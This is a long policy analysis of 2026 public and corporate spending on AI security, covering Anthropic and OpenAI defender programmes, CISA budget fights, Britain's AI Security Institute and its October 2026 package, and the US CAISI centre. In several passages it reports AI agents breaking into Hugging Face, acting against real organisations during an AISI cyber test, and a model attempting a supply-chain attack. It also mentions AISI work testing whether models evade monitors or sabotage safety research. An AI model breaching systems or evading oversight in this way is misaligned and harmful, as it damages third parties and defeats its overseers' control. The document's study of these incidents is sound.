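Anthropic responded with Project Glasswing, which provided Mythos Preview for defensive work to organisations that build or defend widely used software. The partners include Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. According to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in model credits. It also donated $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, which work on the security of open-source software, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

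The $4 million in donations matters more than its size suggests. If finding a flaw and writing a working attack to prove it used $2,000 of credits, the $100 million in credits would cover 50,000 flaws. The $4 million would pay one experienced engineer to check and repair them for 20 years, assuming a cost of $200,000 a year. Apple and Microsoft can pay their own engineers, but volunteers maintain much of the open-source software that everyone else depends on. A model can draft a repair for them, but a person still has to decide whether it is safe to install.

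OpenAI began on a smaller scale. Its *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes a scheme that makes its models easier for defenders to use but still bans using them to build malware or steal data, along with $10 million in credits for teams with a record of fixing flaws. In May, OpenAI launched Daybreak, a service for vetted defenders. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* explains that the Blue tier offers OpenAI's main models for common tasks and the Red tier offers specialised models for more sensitive work. After a series of attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in help.

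On 3 September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) committed $1 billion to organisations that can't afford much security, such as water utilities, local governments and community banks. This was a thousand times as much as OpenAI's earlier commitment.

| Programme | Amount pledged | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Project Glasswing | up to $100 million | Model credits |
| Anthropic: Project Glasswing | $4 million | Cash donations |
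| OpenAI: Cybersecurity Grant Program | $10 million | Model credits |
| OpenAI: help after the water attacks | up to $1 million | Model credits, access and technical help |
| OpenAI: Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | $1 billion | Subsidised access, training and support |

Of the roughly $1.1 billion in the table, only $4 million is clearly cash, which is less than 0.4%.

OpenAI says in one passage that its $1 billion covers access, training, technical support and partnerships, and in another that all of it is subsidised access. TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* calls it AI credits. Recipients of subsidised access may still pay part of the price, and OpenAI doesn't say whether the $1 billion is the full price of what they use or only the discount. If it is all credits, defenders use half of them, and running the models costs OpenAI 30% of the list price, the programme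 would cost the company $150 million.

OpenAI's pledge is unusual in having a target date. OpenAI wants defenders to use the $1 billion within six months, so by early March 2027 it should be able to report how much they used. If 10,000 small organisations took part, each would have to use $100,000 worth of AI on average in half a year, which is a lot for a rural water company with one person in charge of computers.

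I think the threat model had some influence on who gets help from these programmes. OpenAI justified its pledge by predicting that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread in the coming months, and it gave priority to poorly protected organisations, where an unskilled attacker with a capable model would do best. Credits also help OpenAI find customers, and on the day of the pledge its partners announced more than 35 products and services that use its cyber models. But a company that only wanted customers would probably have favoured large firms over village waterworks. It is much harder to say how much of the $1 billion OpenAI would have given away for commercial reasons alone.

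### The request to cut CISA

On 3 April, four days before Anthropic announced Glasswing, the White House asked Congress to cut CISA's budget for fiscal 2027 by $707 million. Another budget document listed the proposed cut as $361 million. CyberScoop (2026) suggested that the two documents might use different starting points, because Congress had not yet passed CISA's 2026 budget when the White House prepared the request. Cybersecurity Dive reported a proposed cut of $386 million, based on CISA's detailed request. SiliconANGLE's *White House targets Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency with $707M budget cut* (2026) described a proposed cut of roughly $500 million, from about $2.9 billion to $2.4 billion.

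CISA already had nearly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025, MeriTalk reported in its account of the April request. The agency employed about 3,400 people at the end of the Biden administration, according to CyberScoop's *Trump budget boss Russell Vought open to re-staffing CISA* (2026), so about 2,400 remained.

The request would eliminate 867 positions and leave 2,865, which is more than the number of people CISA seems to have had. This is probably because the request counts funded positions, many of them vacant. It lists 301 vacant positions for elimination. CISA could therefore hire hundreds of people even if the White House got the smaller agency it asked for.

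The White House budget office wrote that CISA had been "more focused on censorship than on protecting the Nation's critical systems". According to SecurityWeek's *White House Seeks to Slash CISA Funding by $707 Million*, the office promised to return the agency to its core mission of protecting federal networks and critical infrastructure while ending "weaponization and waste". The budget office also wanted to remove offices that duplicated others, AFCEA's *U.S. Administration Proposes $707 Million Cut in CISA Programs* reported. The dispute over censorship goes back to the 2020 election, when CISA worked with technology companies against online misinformation and its director called the election the most secure in American history.

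These reasons explain only some of the cuts. The election security team had 14 people, and another 223 positions belonged to a chemical plant inspection programme whose legal authority had lapsed. But the White House also proposed to take $19.3 million from the team that tests critical infrastructure for weaknesses. CISA expected this to mean about 240 fewer penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in), a reduction of 60%. That works out at about $80,000 a test. These tests seem to fall within a core mission of protecting critical infrastructure.

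Most of the growth in the request was to protect the government itself. A programme that monitors federal networks would get $66 million more. CISA's regional operations would lose $42 million and 71 of the advisers who help local governments and utilities, and its partners would lose $45 million for training. The exceptions included 53 new coordinators to work with the states, but the general pattern resembles the firm Gordon and Loeb describe, which protects its own assets and underinvests in protecting other people's.

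### Congress before and after the summer

Congress had resisted a similar request a year earlier. For fiscal 2026 the White House wanted to cut CISA's budget by $495 million, and a House panel approved a cut of $135 million, according to CyberScoop's *House committee sets CISA budget cut at $135M, not Trump's $495M*. In January 2026 negotiators agreed on a bill that included money for CISA to fill "critical" positions, as Federal News Network reported in *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service* (2026). But CISA belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, and Democrats were demanding changes to that department's immigration enforcement. The dispute led to a record lapse in the department's annual funding, including CISA's (Bloomberg Government, *House Panel Releases $65 Billion Homeland Security Bill*, 2026).

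The House began work on the 2027 budget in June, two months after the world learned about Mythos. Its Republican majority proposed $2.4 billion for CISA. According to the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Releases FY27 Homeland Security Appropriations Bill* (2026), this included $31 million to hire people for critical positions, and the committee also moved $100 million from earlier appropriations to CISA's core work. The House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Republican 2027 Homeland Security Funding Bill Falls Short* (2026) describes the proposal as a cut of more than $250 million. The committee approved the bill on 11 June by 34 votes to 27, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Homeland Security Appropriations Act* (2026).

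The House panel accepted 27% of the cut that the White House wanted for 2026. For 2027, it accepted at least 35% if the White House wanted to cut $707 million, or about 69% if it wanted to cut $361 million. The comparison is rough because the starting points differ, but it gives no sign that Mythos made the House more generous. The committee justified the $31 million by citing foreign adversaries such as China.

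Efforts to rebuild CISA's staff began before the summer's incidents. In March its acting director planned to hire more than 300 people. In June the secretary of homeland security, Markwayne Mullin, told Congress he wanted 600 more. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, replied on 30 June that he was willing to discuss it but had received no formal request. At $200,000 a person, 600 people would cost $120 million a year, and the House's $31 million would pay for 155.

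Then OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. By 29 July a growing number of Republicans, including some who had voted for the cuts, wanted to rehire CISA staff and restore the agency's funding, according to Raw Story's *Republicans scramble to rescue security agency after gutting it to appease Trump* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. Representative Morgan Luttrell, who had once voted to stop paying CISA's director, now called the agency valuable. What politicians said, at least, was close to what Birkland would predict after a focusing event.

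In August, Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, to study the staff losses at CISA, Greig (2026) reported in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*. In September, three Democrats introduced a bill that would require CISA to assess its own workforce. The administration's budget request still included cuts at that point, according to Starks (2026) in *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce*.

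Representative Josh Gottheimer's AI Cyber Defense Act, introduced the same day, comes closest to funding defence against the new threat. It would authorize $100 million from 2027 to 2031 to give operators of critical infrastructure free use of leading AI models through CISA. Gottheimer was responding to the attacks on water systems and argued that many communities couldn't afford the AI needed to find and patch flaws in their systems. But Starks (2026) points out in *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal* that Congress would have to appropriate the money separately. The authorization averages $20 million a year, almost exactly what the White House wanted to cut from CISA's penetration tests.

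Congress postponed the decision. A stopgap bill extended a law on sharing information about cyber threats until 11 December, along with a programme that protects federal networks (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). In early November CISA was running on stopgap funding that also expired on 11 December. Stopgap bills usually continue the previous year's spending, so this one held off both the proposed cut and any large restoration of funding.

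Democrats won both houses of Congress that month. Starks (2026) reported in *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* that their incoming committee leaders want to reverse the cuts and hire faster. But Mullin expected rebuilding the staff to take about 12 months, possibly longer, after the Senate confirms a new director, according to a letter published by Rep. Walkinshaw's office (2026).

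OpenAI's $1 billion is larger than the highest figure for the CISA cut, but it would be a poor replacement. A water utility with credits still needs someone to explain which flaws matter and how to fix them without shutting off the water, and CISA's field advisers do some of that work. OpenAI recognises this problem and is running a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which shares threat warnings with state and local bodies, to train defenders and help them use Daybreak. The Department of Homeland Security had earlier ended that centre's federal funding, according to Sen. Warner's office (2026).

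### Money elsewhere in the federal budget

CISA's budget is only part of what the US government spends on cyber defence. Matishak reported in *DHS chief signals efforts to reshape CISA* that Mullin was content for the Treasury to lead on AI-enabled financial threats, because he thought AI's biggest threats came from people seeking financial gain. The House's Homeland Security bill also includes $11.3 million for the department's own "enhanced cybersecurity protections" and $5 million for a cybercrime centre, according to CyberScoop's *Hill Dems hammer GOP for $250M CISA budget cut*.

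Military and intelligence spending could outweigh all of this, but the totals are too broad to show whether it does. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* describes a draft bill with nearly $1.1 trillion for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. If one-thousandth of that went to protecting AI systems or defending against AI-enabled attacks, it would be nearly $1.1 billion, more than any estimate of the CISA cut. The headline categories are pay, munitions, missile defence and aircraft, so a sum of that size could easily be part of a larger programme.

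The Senate's separate defence policy bill is more specific about cyber. Starks reports that it would require a component inventory for every AI product sold to the Defense Department, as a security measure. It would also broadly permit contractors to own and run offensive cyber operations. Both provisions could lead to spending, though the bill would only authorize it, and any spending under the second would go to attack.

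### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The labs withheld the details and said there was no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses don't affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Both labs moved up their switch to those standards to the first half of 2027. Three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" the same switch, The Record reported.

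Whoever owns a system generally has to pay for changing its encryption, so Anthropic and OpenAI will pay for their own switch, as will banks and software companies that follow them. The best-known estimate for the federal government, from a 2024 White House report, is that moving priority systems to new encryption would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035. The estimate came with no appropriation, and it excludes national security systems, the networks that most concern the National Security Agency.

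Spread evenly over eleven years, $7.1 billion is about $650 million a year. Requiring agencies to finish the last nine years of work in four would raise the annual cost to about $1.5 billion, even if the total stayed the same. Congress had little opportunity to provide the difference. The House committee had approved its Homeland Security bill six months before the announcement, and stopgap funding usually prevents agencies from starting new programmes. Until Congress acts, an agency that wants to move faster has to postpone something else.

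The government had already decided to replace the old encryption because of a different threat model, in which a future quantum computer breaks it. Only the extra cost of replacing it sooner can therefore be attributed to the AI findings.

### Why cyber money moves quickly, and when it doesn't

One explanation for the speed of the labs' programmes is that cyber attacks happen all the time, so organisations that have just been attacked, such as water companies, don't need a forecast to persuade them of the threat. Results are also easy to check. An engineer can confirm a flaw by running the attack, then repair it and run the attack again, whereas a trial of biological uplift can take months and still leave experts arguing. Banks and software companies also already pay for security, so a lab that helps them can expect to recover some of its spending.

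The cryptography case suggests that a threat can change plans without causing frequent harm. The labs changed their schedules even though they reported no attack using the weaknesses. Britain's cyber security agency could confirm that the discovery was valid, and the replacement standards already existed, so it was possible to act at once.

CISA's case suggests that frequent harm and checkable results aren't enough to protect a programme's funding. Attacks on water systems were common in 2026, and a penetration test gives about as clear a result as any safeguard can. The White House still proposed to cut the tests by 60%. It drafted the request before Anthropic announced Mythos, which excuses the original figure, but it hadn't changed the request five months after the announcement.

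CISA's outside services lack a buyer. The utilities that most need a free penetration test can't pay for one, and the benefit goes largely to their customers. The White House did ask for more money to protect the government's own networks.

President Trump's quarrel with CISA is a serious rival explanation for the cuts, since it could have led to them whatever the threat. But the Texas water pilot was set up by a different office, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, to help protect water systems. Starks reports that private companies supplied the pilot's cyber and AI services voluntarily, with no significant budget behind them. So an office with no such quarrel also found little money for defenders who can't pay. The new Congress will provide a better test. If it restores CISA's staff and penetration tests without another large attack, the quarrel probably mattered more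 than the lack of a buyer.

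## Britain: the AI Security Institute and the October 2026 Budget

While Congress was putting off a decision on CISA, the British government announced hundreds of millions of pounds for protection against AI. Britain is a useful case because its government budgeted twice, a year apart, for the AI Security Institute (AISI), its research body for testing advanced AI. The government published a spending plan for AISI in October 2025. In October 2026, after Mythos and the break-in at Hugging Face, it announced much more money for AISI and for new biological and cyber programmes.

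### From a taskforce to a flat budget

AISI grew out of a taskforce that the government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, and in February 2025 ministers changed "Safety" to "Security". The £100 million was a start-up pledge, so it isn't comparable with the later annual figures.

AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), allocated it £66 million for the financial year 2025–26 and £60 million a year from 2026–27 to 2029–30, a four-year total of £240 million (DSIT 2025). The drop from £66 million to £60 million is a 9% cut in cash terms. If prices rise by 2% a year, the £60 million for 2029–30 will buy 16% less than the £66 million did in 2025–26.

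DSIT's total research budget was due to grow faster than inflation. Of the nine programmes in the plan, only AISI and Britain's contribution to EU research schemes were due to get less in 2029–30 than in 2025–26. The EU figure falls partly because a temporary guarantee is ending. In a footnote, DSIT described AISI's allocation as enough to "maintain current operations", which resembles the incremental budgeting Wildavsky described.

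These are planned allocations. DSIT warned that they are a guide and may differ from actual spending, because it can move money between years and away from programmes that underspend.

The £240 million dates from the Spending Review of June 2025, in which the Treasury set departments' budgets for several years. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that it was part of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme to build up the country's AI industry and spread the use of AI. Research on AI's dangers was therefore allocated 12% of the plan's funding.

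AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, compared with a little over 30 researchers in May 2024. If 100 staff cost £150,000 each a year, they would use £15 million of the £66 million, leaving £51 million for other staff, computing, outside contracts and grants. AISI also has priority access to national computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, but it shares them with other researchers, so that figure is a poor guide to how much compute AISI gets.

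### The threats AISI studies

In its May 2025 research agenda, the AI Security Institute named six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, harm to society from widespread AI use, and AI that manipulates people. Dual-use science, which is research that can be used for good or harm, includes the biological threat. Concentration of power is not on the list, although harm to society could include parts of it.

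AISI's cyber work follows the early steps of the chain from scenario to spending. AISI and government security experts identify scenarios that could lead to serious harm, then work out which abilities a model would need and how skilled its user would have to be. By May 2025, AISI had built more than 80 automated tests of those abilities. Cyber specialists also work with models directly, because automated tests often understate what a model can do when an expert uses it.

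For autonomous systems, AISI borrows methods from the nuclear and aviation industries. One is fault tree analysis, which starts from an accident and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. AISI then splits each dangerous ability into smaller ones and tests them separately, often in simulated websites and networks.

AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. AISI's findings can therefore reach the people who set budgets long before the public sees them, if ever. A search of published threat assessments could miss those that most influenced British spending.

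The research agenda does not show how staff and money are divided among the six areas, but AISI's blog gives a rough idea. Of 41 posts between February and 26 October 2026, eight were mainly about AI's hacking abilities or cyber defence, and about ten were about models evading control or acting without permission. Only two were about biology. Most of the others described software tools, testing methods and partnerships.

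AISI's blog doesn't show that biology gets a twentieth of the institute's effort, because AISI deliberately left the details of its dual-use science work out of the agenda and has good reason to publish least where the information is most dangerous. Finke's count of the labs' papers had a similar problem, since it couldn't include secret research. The blog is better evidence about loss of control, which clearly gets a substantial part of AISI's attention. For instance, an AISI red team attacks the systems AI companies use to monitor their own models and tests whether models would sabotage safety research.

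AISI also failed to control AI agents during a routine cyber test in 2026. Agents acted against real people and organisations, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that others rely on). On 1 October AISI described the changes it had made to secure its testing environment and the work that remained. Like OpenAI, it had a budget for testing dangerous abilities but had not contained the tests well enough. Its flat funding of £60 million a year was set before anyone knew about the cost of better containment.

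### The Alignment Project

Britain's most specific spending on loss of control is the Alignment Project, a fund led by AISI that pays outside researchers to find ways of making AI systems act as people intend. AISI launched it in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 it had £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. AISI and its partners chose 60 projects in eight countries from more than 800 applications. The average grant was therefore about £450,000. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and researchers can also get computing time and advice from AISI's staff.

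OpenAI's £5.6 million contribution, the $7.5 million commitment mentioned earlier, equals nearly half of the growth from £15 million to £27 million. Other funders include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, several philanthropic funds, and Canadian and Australian public bodies. Adding the £27 million to the £66 million would overstate what Britain spends, because not all of the £27 million is British public money and some of it may come out of AISI's own budget.

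The government gave two reasons for the fund: powerful models could act in ways that are hard to anticipate or control, and people will use AI more if they trust it. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called trust one of the biggest barriers to adoption. A government that cared only about adoption could have built trust more cheaply than by funding long-term research on systems that don't exist yet. This research has few other funders outside the labs, so much of it would probably not have happened without the fund. The threat model therefore seems to have shaped the spending.

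In February the government also promised a second round for that summer. According to the project's website, applications are now closed and AISI is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expects to offer other academic grants. The website gives no reason, but the first round seems to have used up the money. All £27 million is described there as awarded, so a second round would have needed new contributions.

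If focusing events drove the Alignment Project's funding, the summer of 2026 should have been an excellent time to raise money for it. But the project pays for research that may take years, and ministers who have just seen AI agents break into computers are likely to want something that stops the next break-in.

### What the October package contains

On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) set out four security programmes worth £415 million. The table splits the biosecurity programme into its two parts.

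| Programme | Announced sum | Share of £415 million |
|---|---|---|
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | 24% |
| Biological surveillance and medical countermeasures | £65 million | 16% |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre | £70 million | 17% |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | 14% |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | 29% |

Biosecurity therefore gets about 40%, the two cyber programmes 31% and AISI 29%. The NERV Centre will use AI to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy. The Cyber Shield will use AI agents to defend against attacks, and £25 million of its funding is for a competition among British AI and security firms. Stan (2026) noted in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* that the Treasury had not announced when the government would start using these tools or how far they would act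 without human oversight.

AISI's 29% share of the package cannot be assigned to a single threat, because AISI works on cyber attack, biology and loss of control, and the Treasury did not divide the institute's money among them. If a quarter of that £120 million went to cyber work, cyber's share of the package would rise from 31% to 39%.

Koopman (2026) reported in *Budget 2026* that the government added £40 million to the package on Budget day for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls, and £24 million for cyber security in public services such as hospitals and schools. These additions bring the security items to £479 million. Biosecurity's share falls to 34% and AISI's to 25%, while cyber's rises slightly to 32% and the new unit gets 8%.

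Headline totals were larger because they included industrial policy. Dunya News' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) described a whole package of about £600 million as security funding. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) added the individual items up to £621 million, of which £206 million, or a third, was for purposes other than security, including investment in British AI companies, a chip design academy and local partnerships. The £64 million from Budget day brings the total to £685 million, so the "more than £700 million" in Budget-day reports must also include something else, perhaps the £10 million a year for studying AI's effects on jobs.

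The Treasury gave no period for any of the four security programmes, though it said that a smaller item, £23 million for a new AI Economics Institute, covers three years. AISI's annual budget depends heavily on the period. If its £120 million comes on top of the planned £60 million a year, spreading it over the three years from 2027–28 to 2029–30 would raise the annual budget by two-thirds, to £100 million. Spreading it over two years would double the budget to £120 million, and spreading it over five would raise the budget to £84 million, assuming the £60 million continues after 2030. In each case AISI would more than recover the cut planned in 2025.

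It is also unclear how much of the £415 million is new. The Treasury called AISI's money "additional", which is a good sign that it comes on top of the earlier plan. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) describes all the Budget's policies as "fully funded over the forecast", which means the government has found the money for its plans as a whole. But a department can still pay for a new centre by closing an old programme, without increasing its total spending.

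### Credits worth twice the public money

OpenAI and Anthropic will support the AI Biosecurity Lab with up to £200 million, twice what the government is providing. Stan (2026) reported in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that this support consists of credits and model access, with no cash. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), OpenAI will provide £100 million in compute and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support, so part of its figure may be staff time.

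The Cabinet Office says the lab is backed by up to £300 million, but that total is misleading because it combines two kinds of money. If the £200 million were all credits, it would cost the companies £30 million on the assumptions used earlier for OpenAI's $1 billion pledge. The lab also can't use credits to pay scientists, buy sequencing machines or rent a building.

The lab might struggle to use all of its £200 million of credits. If it spends its £100 million of public money over five years, with half going on scientists who cost £150,000 a year each, it could employ 67 of them. To use all the credits over the same period, each scientist would have to use about £600,000 of AI a year, four times what the scientist costs. The lab could do this by having large numbers of AI agents search through genetic data around the clock, but most biologists don't work that way.

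The best argument for accepting the credits is that they come with trusted access, which money can't easily buy. AI companies block many requests about dangerous pathogens, as Anthropic's biology filters do, and a lab that studies such pathogens would keep running into those blocks without trusted access. The credits also leave more of the public money for staff and equipment, and they make the companies contribute to defences against a harm that their own products could increase, which a firm has no financial reason to do in Gordon and Loeb's model.

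The main argument against relying on American models is that someone else can take away access. In 2026 the Trump administration barred testing bodies outside the United States from using the newest American models. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that AISI has since resumed its tests, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A biosecurity lab built around American models could lose access in the same way, possibly during an outbreak. Narayan argued in the Treasury's announcement that Britain "cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas", but the Treasury welcomed £200 million of American credits in the same announcement.

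The lab could keep a fallback in case it loses access to a company's models. It will have partnerships with Google DeepMind, which is based in London but American-owned, and with Basecamp Research, a British company that makes AI models for biology. It could also run open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own computers. AISI found in 2026 that two leading open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the gap is similar in biology, losing access would set the lab back by months, provided its software could work with more than one company's models.

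Independence from donors is a smaller problem for the biosecurity lab than it would be for AISI. The lab will be a separate non-profit that looks for outbreaks and helps to develop vaccines, so it won't judge whether its donors' models are safe to release. AISI does judge them, and OpenAI and Anthropic also help to pay for its Alignment Project, so a company that disliked a test result could respond by cutting that funding. The government also wants philanthropists to help fund the biosecurity lab, which would make the lab less dependent on the two companies.

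### Threat assessments, incidents or industrial policy?

The summer's incidents best explain the £40 million unit for rogue agents. On 12 October, following cases in which models hacked organisations during tests, Narayan announced work on how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) named loss of control as a risk to essential services such as hospitals, and warned that an incident involving agents could spread faster than the emergencies governments are used to. The unit received its budget sixteen days later. AISI had been studying the same threat since at least 2024, but its research had not prompted anything similar.

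Biosecurity got £165 million, more than the two main cyber programmes together. Incidents do not explain the programme, because the agents broke into computers and had nothing to do with pathogens. Officials had already identified the biological threat. It was on AISI's list in 2025, and the head of MI5 warned about it in the same month as the Budget. The Cabinet Office also cited it as a reason for the lab, writing that more capable AI "could lower barriers to harmful activity". The programme therefore meets the first section's conditions of timing and citation.

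The government might have bought something similar anyway. The lab's initial plans are for earlier detection and faster vaccines, which also protect people against natural outbreaks, and Covid-19 had already given every government a reason to want them. A programme designed mainly around AI-assisted attackers might have put more into making dangerous materials harder to obtain. Still, earlier detection and faster vaccines would help against an attack whatever the attacker's method, so choosing them is not evidence that officials ignored the threat.

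The link from threat model to budget is most complete for the cyber money. In the spring of 2026, the UK government's *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026) cited the thousands of unknown flaws that Mythos had found and AISI's tests of the model. Government teams then tried using AI to find flaws in their own systems. By October two pilots had helped identify and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses. Narayan also reported that a central monitoring service had helped cut the time taken to repair a known weakness from 50 days to eight. The NERV Centre seems to apply the same approach to the rest of the economy.

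Birkland's point about ready-made proposals also fits this part of the package. In the week before the Treasury's announcement, flaws in a common web programming language took government websites offline across Europe. A £70 million centre is unlikely to have been planned in a week, but the outage made it easier to defend.

Mythos had much less effect on civilian cyber spending in Washington, where the White House kept its proposal to cut CISA. The British government also put £24 million into defending hospitals, schools and councils, which are much like the American water utilities that can't pay for their own penetration tests. Public ownership may partly explain the difference. When attackers shut down a British state hospital, ministers are accountable and the Treasury bears much of the cost, so protecting it is closer to protecting the government's own assets.

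Public spending may not be the largest part of Britain's response to cyber threats. Ministers will consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches. Wider liability would give companies a reason to spend more on security, as in the extended Gordon–Loeb model. Private firms would bear that cost, and it would not appear in any Budget.

Industrial policy accounts for the £206 million of other items and some of the security money, such as the Cyber Shield's £25 million competition for British firms. The UK government's *100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* describes an industrial scheme that also includes testing the security of AI agents. When the Treasury introduced the security programmes, it argued that the economic opportunities of AI depend on resilience to attack and that the package would give investors confidence. *UK Budget 2026* (Chapman,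 2026) likewise describes the AI money as serving both security and sovereignty, alongside priority access to the electricity grid for important data centres.

But industrial policy explains the government's choice of suppliers better than its choice of which threats to address. A government interested only in industry would have had little reason to give £120 million to AISI, which sells nothing and sometimes publishes embarrassing findings about the companies Britain wants to attract. It also wouldn't have needed a unit for rogue agents.

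The spending also has an institutional explanation. 凤凰网's *英国拨款1亿英镑建AI生物安全实验室 OpenAI、Anthropic提供最高2亿英镑模型额度* (2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg report, describes Britain's strategy of setting up specialised AI bodies outside existing departments. It calls AISI the best-funded government body in the world that regularly tests the most advanced models. AISI's success in recruiting technical staff gave ministers a model to copy, and the Cabinet Office explicitly compares the biosecurity lab to AISI. Baumgartner and Jones would expect budgets to jump when new bodies take over an issue, and most of the £479 million goes to bodies or programmes that didn't exist a year earlier.

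The 2025 plan is the best evidence that threat assessments were not enough by themselves. AISI published its list of threats in May 2025, and five months later DSIT planned to cut AISI's budget. By October 2026, Mythos had shown what AI could do to computer systems, agents had attacked real organisations, and Britain had a new chancellor, John Healey, a former defence secretary presenting his first Budget. Any of these could have led the government to release the money. The incidents and Mythos seem the most likely reasons for the timing, because ministers cited both before the Budget. Threat assessments better explain how the government divided the security money, especially the £165 million for a danger that had not yet made the news.

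## The United States: the federal centre that tests AI models

The United States set up a federal centre for testing AI models in 2023, the same year as Britain. The centre has since had three names, but its budget has stayed close to $10 million a year. That is about an eighth of what Britain's AISI gets, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

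The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. For fiscal 2027, the White House asked Congress to more than double the centre's funding while cutting NIST's by more than half.

### Three names

The Biden administration called the centre the AI Safety Institute. According to the EA Crux Project's wiki page *US AI Safety Institute*, the institute had an initial budget of $10 million and signed formal agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. It had no direct power to regulate the labs, so its work depended on their cooperation.

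In June 2025 the Trump administration gave the centre a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By March 2026 it had five focus areas, listed in a presentation (NIST, 2026). Three concerned adoption and competition: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, and tracking the rivalry with China. The other two were deploying American AI securely and protecting it from adversaries. The list presents American AI mostly as something to protect, and doesn't mention biological weapons or loss of control.

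By November 2026 the centre was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of any kind, so the name doesn't show that the centre now studies AI far beyond human ability. NIST's general web page on its AI work, *Super intelligence* (2017, last edited 30 September 2026), uses the term the same way and still describes that work as research, testing, guidelines and standards.

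### Seven figures for one small budget

Published figures for the centre's budget range from $10 million to $100 million, mostly because they refer to different stages of the budget process.

| Amount | What it is | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | Law |
| $11 million | NIST's baseline for the centre | Starting point for the 2027 request |
| $15 million | A think tank's figure for the operating budget | Outside estimate |
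| $27 million | Request for 2027 in NIST's full budget submission | Request |
| $28 million | The same request in NIST's June slides | Request |
| $20 million a year | House bill covering 2027 to 2032 | Proposed authorization |
| $100 million a year | Amendment to that bill | Withdrawn |

Trump signed the 2026 appropriation on 23 January, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). In a statement issued with the bill, Congress directed at least $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement work, including "up to" $10 million for the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. The $10 million is a maximum, so NIST could give the centre less and still follow the instruction.

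NIST's own baseline is $56 million for all its AI work and $11 million for the centre, each $1 million above the figure Congress set. The $56 million is consistent with Congress's minimum for AI work, but the $11 million exceeds its maximum for the centre, unless some of the centre's baseline funding comes from elsewhere in NIST. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants a larger centre, gives the centre's operating budget as "only $15 million", which may include money from other sources.

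The two versions of the 2027 request seem to differ because of an inflation adjustment. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* adds $16 million to the centre's $11 million, for a total of $27 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides by two NIST officials, adds $17 million, for a total of $28 million. NIST requested $73 million for all its AI work, $17 million more than in 2026, but about $0.9 million of the increase is an inflation adjustment. The slides seem to count this adjustment as new money for the centre, so $27 million is the better figure.

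### What the request would pay for

NIST wants the centre to lead American testing of commercial AI systems, "including for cybersecurity and chemical/biological-related threats". The centre would also analyse China's leading models and their vulnerabilities, and assess AI progress at home and abroad. These plans are more specific about danger than the March focus areas. But NIST's first aim is to speed up innovation and help American AI dominate foreign competitors. It cites the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's 2025 strategy, for that aim.

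These purposes don't include loss of control or concentration of power, though NIST mentions "national security threats" in general, and a test of capabilities could show that a model is good at evading its operators. The White House sent its budget to Congress on 3 April, three months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But the threat was not new, since Britain's AISI was already studying autonomous systems in 2025.

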